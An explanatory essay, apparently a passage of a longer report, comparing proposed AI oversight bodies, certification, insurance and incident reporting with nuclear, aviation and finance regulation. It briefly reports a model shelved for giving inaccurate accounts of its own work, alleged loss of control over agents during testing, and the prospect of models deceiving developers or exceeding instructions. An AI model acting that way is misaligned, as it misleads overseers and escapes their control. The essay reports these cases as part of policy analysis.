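David Victor, a public policy professor on INPO's advisory board, proposes a similar body for AI in *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). He separates two jobs of regulation, learning about new risks and punishing firms that break rules, and would give the new body only the first. It would start with the big companies working in the United States and expand from there. Utilities lend INPO some of their staff, but Victor expects AI companies to guard their key engineers and trade secrets,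 so the body would have to hire its own experts. He regards Anthropic's embedded evaluators as similar to INPO's but not independent enough.

AI companies have mostly looked to finance instead. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded regulator that polices US brokers under government oversight. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that independent technical experts would hold most of the board's seats. At first, companies would volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

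OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Its planned name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the three companies meant to launch it without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027.

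An AI equivalent of FINRA without legal backing or government oversight would lack much of what gives FINRA its authority. Federal law authorised FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve its rules. Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* (2026) adds that an AI equivalent would need its own law, partly to protect its members from accusations of running a cartel.

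Commentators disagree about how much government involvement the arrangement needs. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, sees a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies but says they cannot replace public oversight. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setters and auditors to a regulator that the White House controls. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency like the FAA, with legal power to block unsafe models.

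Another option is certification. In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven US compliance schemes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They then compared four ways to protect AI systems from theft and misuse.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
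| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation to supply federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Light |

Under industry certification, outside auditors would examine each company, and a public register would list those that passed. Mitch and colleagues think companies might follow rules more sincerely if they had helped to write them, but they expect the standards to be lenient, because strict ones would discourage companies from joining. These are judgements rather than measurements. Responsible Care has required outside certification since 2005, and researchers could not detect any effect on members' accidents or emissions.

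Trout proposes an insurer that the major AI developers would own together, as utilities own NEIL. It would cover catastrophic losses that ordinary policies usually exclude. As with NEIL, its value for safety would depend on how well it monitored its members. The Institute for Law & AI points out that insurers gain directly when their customers reduce their risks, so the new insurer would have a reason to monitor its members well.

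Trout doubts that such an insurer would form unless the law required developers to buy catastrophe cover and barred them from insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research. The hardest part would be setting premiums, because an AI insurer would start with very little comparable to the decades of plant records and the INPO evaluations that NEIL can use.

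### The missing licence

When the airline and nuclear industries set up their voluntary programmes, the FAA could already ground an airline and the NRC could close a reactor. AI companies need no comparable licence. The EU can now fine developers, and Illinois will require them to register from January 2027, but neither approves models before release.

Victor thinks the US government may also have lost the ability to credibly threaten AI companies with regulation, whoever is president. The best counterexample is from June 2026, when the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models. That showed the government could act quickly, but without published criteria a company cannot know how to avoid the same treatment.

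*Beyond Training* (2026) rates ways of governing AI models while they are in use. It ranks self-regulation without an independent certifier as the weakest of four scenarios, with three mechanisms blocked because each needs a trusted third party to vouch for the results. The paper acknowledges that this finding follows largely from how it defines self-regulation. An industry body with accredited laboratories could score higher.

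The White House accord will be a small test of whether signatories keep their promises when they have no licence to lose. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the six signatories agreed on 3 December to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. If some of them miss these dates and nothing happens, Victor's doubts will look justified. If they all meet the dates, that will be weaker evidence against his doubts, since hiring an auditor is much easier than acting on a bad report.

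### Competing on the dangerous feature

Airlines compete on fares and routes but cooperate on safety. The Conversation's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* (2025) lists this cooperation among the reasons flying became so safe. It proposes an AI version of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, the group through which the aviation industry and the government share data and agree on safety measures.

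The abilities that make an AI model dangerous, such as finding flaws in software, are often the ones customers pay for, whereas an airline gains nothing from a more dangerous aircraft. Trout argues that the race for market share distorts research spending, and that companies spend too little on safety research because rivals benefit from the results for free. US nuclear utilities had less of this problem when they founded INPO, since most were local monopolies.

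AI companies can reply that they do hold models back. Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that on 30 November the leaders of both companies pointed to their own recent pauses. They also asked for tighter rules, as one would expect if pausing alone puts a company at a disadvantage.

Sometimes the safer decision is also better for sales. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it gave inaccurate accounts of its own work, which customers would also have disliked. A harder case would be a model that customers wanted and a rival had already matched. Anthropic's current policy no longer commits it to stopping in that situation. If companies held back such models for months at a time, that would be strong evidence that they can agree not to compete on safety.

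### Small incidents and rare disasters

Aviation learns from many small errors that pilots report without being punished. The Frontier Model Forum wants AI companies to learn from how aviation and nuclear power share information, but says the AI field is still in the early stages of building channels for doing so. Hatz's review includes a proposal for developers to decide in advance which events they must report.

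This method may miss the risks that worry people most. Suppose AI had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. There would still be about a 90% chance of going ten years without one, so people could learn little about the danger from a quiet decade. Airlines can check whether their accident rates are falling.

AI does produce near misses, however. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Other companies could learn from each case, as the operators at Three Mile Island could have learned from the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977. Misuse is harder to learn from this way, because someone using a model to develop a biological weapon might not cause a smaller accident first. The model's refusals and the company's records of suspicious requests might still give some warning.

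A shared record of near misses would show how far aviation's method carries over to AI. If serious AI incidents usually followed smaller ones of the same kind, companies could prevent many serious incidents by fixing the causes early, but incident reporting would prevent few of them if they mostly came without warning. Nobody can yet check which is the case, because companies keep most of the information to themselves and state law does not require them to report most near misses.

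### Failures that nobody can list

Engineers know many of the ways an aircraft can fail and can test for them. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) treats aviation as a useful but imperfect example for AI. AI models change so quickly that an audit before release has to assess a system that is still changing, and people disagree more about what to measure than about airworthiness. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, has gone further and called outside assessments of AI "pseudoscience", according to Eastland in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*.

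Some proposals depend heavily on measurements that do not yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that OpenAI's plan for federal rules describes the preemption of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors needed to make it work.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, suggest that developers write safety cases like those British offshore regulators require, which are also common in aviation and nuclear power. They accept that much work remains before these could guide important decisions. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025), which is about AI in nuclear plants, predicts that it will be difficult to provide the certainty nuclear regulators require using traditional safety cases.

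Mature industries also overlook failures, as nuclear engineers did with the corrosion at Davis-Besse. Safety management systems exist partly because nobody can list every hazard in advance. AI companies can therefore adopt their routines for finding problems and checking controls more easily than an airworthiness test.

The FAA's method requires a firm to estimate how likely each hazard is, which is hard to do for AI. The tool room manager in the FAA's example could make this estimate because uncalibrated tools had gone out before, but an AI company has no such record for a model that might deceive its developers or help to make a weapon. Comparing the risks companies identified before releasing each model with the problems that later appeared would show whether their estimates are improving.

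### A small number of companies

A few companies build most of the leading AI models, which gives AI one clear advantage over chemicals or charter flying. Victor thinks a small consortium could therefore cover most of the frontier market. TechCentral reports that the heads of Microsoft and OpenAI backed Hassabis's plan within a day, and that Elon Musk of xAI called it "a good starting point for discussions".

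The number of companies may not stay small. Victor warns that delay will bring in more, in China as well as the United States. Hassabis has not explained how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. He hopes companies will want the prestige of having a model important enough to test, but Camacho reported that INPO has had trouble recruiting nuclear startups, which gives some reason for doubt.

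Free Systems' *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* argues that self-governance needs every company at the frontier, and doubts that Project Glasswing could become an industry-wide body without OpenAI. Through the project, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to a powerful model so that they can secure their software.

A cartel is also easier to run in an industry with few companies. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a small group of AI companies should not set the rules for everyone (quoted in Le360). One way to judge the new standards body will be by the share of leading models it tests, including models from companies that did not help found it.

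### Other comparisons

RAND has compared AI with the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and noted that people already use such comparisons to justify particular rules. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* recommends techniques from cybersecurity, finance, environmental protection and general corporate risk management.

Cybersecurity is probably a better guide than aviation to deliberate misuse, because attackers change their methods when defences improve and mechanical faults do not. A company that wants to stop people using its model to build weapons has to keep testing its safeguards against new methods of attack, as software companies do with theirs. Aviation's reporting systems are a closer match for accidents inside the company, such as an agent exceeding its instructions.

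*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* also draws on clinical research, in which independent reviewers oversee trials because a drug company's interests can differ from its patients'. Before a trial begins, clinical researchers generally agree on what it should measure, but AI evaluators are still working out what their evaluations should measure.

The blog Free Systems warns about copying nuclear power. The industry's safety record improved after INPO's creation, but nuclear energy stagnated in the United States for decades, and the blog argues that AI oversight must leave companies room to innovate. INPO probably did not cause the stagnation, since utilities had almost stopped ordering new reactors before it existed. Still, a good safety record was not enough to make the industry grow.
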